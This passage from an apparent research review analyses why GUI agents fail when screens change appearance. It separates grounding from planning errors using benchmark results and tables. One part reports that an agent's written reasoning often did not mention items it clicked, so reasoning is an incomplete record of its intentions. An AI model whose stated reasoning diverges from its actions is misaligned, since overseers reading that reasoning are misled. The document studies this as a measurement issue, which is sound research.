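In other logs, the agent appears to make a planning error but has actually misread the screen. GPT-5.4 mini was supposed to reorder a column of cards to match a reference panel. It mistook the column's current order for the panel's, concluded that the task was already complete and repeated this until it reached the step limit. Someone labeling the run only from its actions would call it a loop.

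Repeated actions ended 55.8% of the failed runs, and the share was between about 48% and 67% in every category. Agents therefore often loop when they are stuck, whatever the cause, so the additional loops in the OpenApps dark theme can't show whether the agent had a grounding or a planning problem.

The share of missed or wrong targets is 11.2% in one set of labels and 31.6% in the other. The shares differ partly because the two sets cover different models. GPT-5.4 also had no categories for slider and drag errors, so it had to put them elsewhere. The fixed rules are biased too, because they assign a default label based on the control and change it only if the log contradicts it. For example, they label a failed slider task as an error in setting the value by default. The resulting shares therefore partly reflect which controls the agents failed to use.

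To check the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 review 20 selected cases, and it changed the category in five. The sample is too small to establish an error rate, but the changes are a reason not to read much into differences of a few points between categories.

The category for missed and wrong targets also combines two kinds of error. In one run, GPT-5 mini tried to drag "Editor" to another list but grabbed "Admin", the row above. This is a grounding error, because the agent intended to move the right item. An agent that deliberately filters the orders instead of the invoices has made a wrong choice, even if it clicks accurately.

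Guan and colleagues state that clutter leads to errors in this combined category, but they do not report the category's share of errors separately for cluttered and plain pages. The labels are therefore weaker evidence for the grounding explanation than the comparison between views.

### Repeated clicks after a change of layout

In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) labelled failures under changes of appearance. They tested eight open agents on 116 Android tasks, each paired with one disturbance. Going by the percentages, 44 of the disturbances changed what the agent saw, such as larger text, a different theme, a different display density or a rotated screen. This group also includes date formats and partly loaded pages, which aren't purely changes of appearance.

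On those tasks, success fell from 54.6% to 29.6% for GUI-Owl-1.5-4B and from 56.8% to 43.2% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The published drop for UI-TARS-1.5-7B is 34.7 points, but its undisturbed score comes from the developers' paper and covers a different set of runs, so that comparison isn't properly paired.

The researchers read the screenshots, actions and reasoning from the failed runs. In the most striking pattern, the agent clicked where the control would have been in the usual layout, hit empty space or a neighbouring element, and then clicked the same point again, in extreme cases dozens of times. The first miss is a grounding error, but repeating it is a planning error because the agent has evidence that the click didn't work and doesn't try anything else. An agent that planned better would fail fewer tasks, even if its clicks were no more accurate.

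Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to positions learned in training, but they don't report how often this pattern occurred or how closely the clicks matched the usual positions. An error in converting coordinates after a rotation or density change could also send every click to the wrong place, as may have happened after the resolution change in AgentHijack.

The team then added a check before each action, in which the same model assesses whether the last action worked and looks for another route if it didn't. The model also checks for pop-ups and signs that the agent has strayed from its task. With this check, GUI-Owl-7B failed 50 of the disturbed tasks instead of 60, and 35 of the undisturbed ones instead of 44. The benefit was about as large on the undisturbed tasks, so the check seems to improve recovery in general rather than solve the specific problem of changed layouts.

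### Accurate clicks on a different item

Changing an item's appearance can also affect whether an agent chooses it, without affecting how accurately the agent clicks. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* tested this on copies of pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. The researchers took the first laptop, pair of earphones, hotel or article on each page and changed its appearance or position in 48 ways, without changing its content. They asked four agents to find the "BEST" item on the page, with 50 trials for each version.

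| Agent | Chose the item, original page | With the most effective background colour | With the item in last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | 26% | 36% | 11% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 36% | 50% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32% | 61% | 12% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28% | 77% | 3% |

The background colour column overstates the typical effect because it shows only the best of several colours for each agent. The average gain over seven colours was 11.7 percentage points, and one shade of purple lowered GLM's rate to 6%. Moving the item to last place had a large effect on every agent, but the agent then has to scroll further to see it, so the result partly reflects how long the agent keeps looking.

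Suppose an agent picks one hotel on the original page but switches to another when that hotel's entry has an orange background. If it clicks the middle of that entry, its grounding is correct, because it hit the item it meant to hit. The prices, ratings and descriptions haven't changed, so if the switch persists after repeated trials average out chance variation, the colour must have affected the decision. A more accurate clicking model would only carry out the same choice more reliably.

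The instruction gives no criteria for the best hotel, so neither choice is wrong by itself. The agent fails because it lets an irrelevant feature decide. This failure would matter to a user who expects the agent to compare the hotels themselves, but it would not show up in a benchmark with a predefined correct button.

But the study doesn't fully separate choices from misses. A click outside the item's bounding box counts as not choosing the item, even if the agent was aiming for it. Enlarging the item also enlarges the box, which makes accidental hits more likely. Yu and colleagues list size among the strongest influences, but in their significance tests the largest size gives a p-value of 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence is stronger for several background colours, for placing the item last and for blurring its whole entry.

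They also recorded how often the agents mentioned the item in their written reasoning. On the original page, GLM mentioned it in 41% of trials and clicked it in 28%. When the item moved to the page header, GLM mentioned it in 92% of trials but clicked it in only 14%. GLM evidently detected the item there but usually clicked elsewhere, which suggests that the misses came more from its decision about where to click than from a failure to see the item.

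The pattern reversed with a green background. GLM clicked the item in 77% of trials but mentioned it in only 40%. If both figures cover the same trials, it clicked the item without mentioning it in at least 37% of them. Some of those clicks may have been bad aim, and the language model that judged the reasoning may have missed some mentions. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an agent's reasoning is a full record of its intentions, an assumption people often make when labeling grounding errors.

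Agents also make wrong choices when there is a clear right answer. In tests by Park and colleagues, agents on screens with user-specific content often selected the wrong item, especially when they first had to navigate to the target. The gap between these screens and screens common to all users grew to between 8.8 and 22.0 percentage points when the target itself came from the user's own content. Because the tests changed the content, they show how such errors arise but not how often a new theme or layout would cause them.

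### Supplying the correct location

The most direct test would give the agent the right location on an altered screen and measure how much of the performance loss disappears. Nobody appears to have published such a test. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closest, but it used predicted locations and did not change the screen's appearance.

Each of their tasks gives the agent a still screenshot and asks for one action that sets a control to an exact state, such as moving a slider to a given value. Before the agent answers, an assistant model can describe the target, predict a box around it, or do both. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the exact state when it served as its own assistant.

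| Help given | Phone | Web | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Description only | 17.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% |
| Predicted box only | 26.1% | 24.7% | 13.1% |
| Description and box | 29.8% | 27.2% | 15.4% |

The description alone made almost no difference, while the box raised success by 8.5 to 12.9 percentage points. This suggests that Gemini usually chose the right control but had trouble placing its click. Correct boxes might have helped more, since some of the predicted ones were presumably wrong. Still, it is odd that Gemini's own predictions helped it so much. It may locate controls better in a separate step, or it may have had trouble giving a single point in the required format. The format problem could also explain its near-zero desktop score.

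A test of appearance changes would need results on both the original and altered screens, with and without giving the agent the correct target locations. Suppose the changes reduce success from 80% to 60% when the agent finds the targets itself, but only from 90% to 85% when it receives the locations. Grounding would then account for about 15 of the 20 points lost, and the other five would come from planning or from operating the controls.

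The agent should name the control it wants before it gets any help. A program should then click that control accurately, even if it is the wrong one. If the researchers marked the correct button from the start, they would also reveal which step to take. ComponentBench would suit this test well because researchers can restyle its pages and a program can read each control's exact position from the browser.
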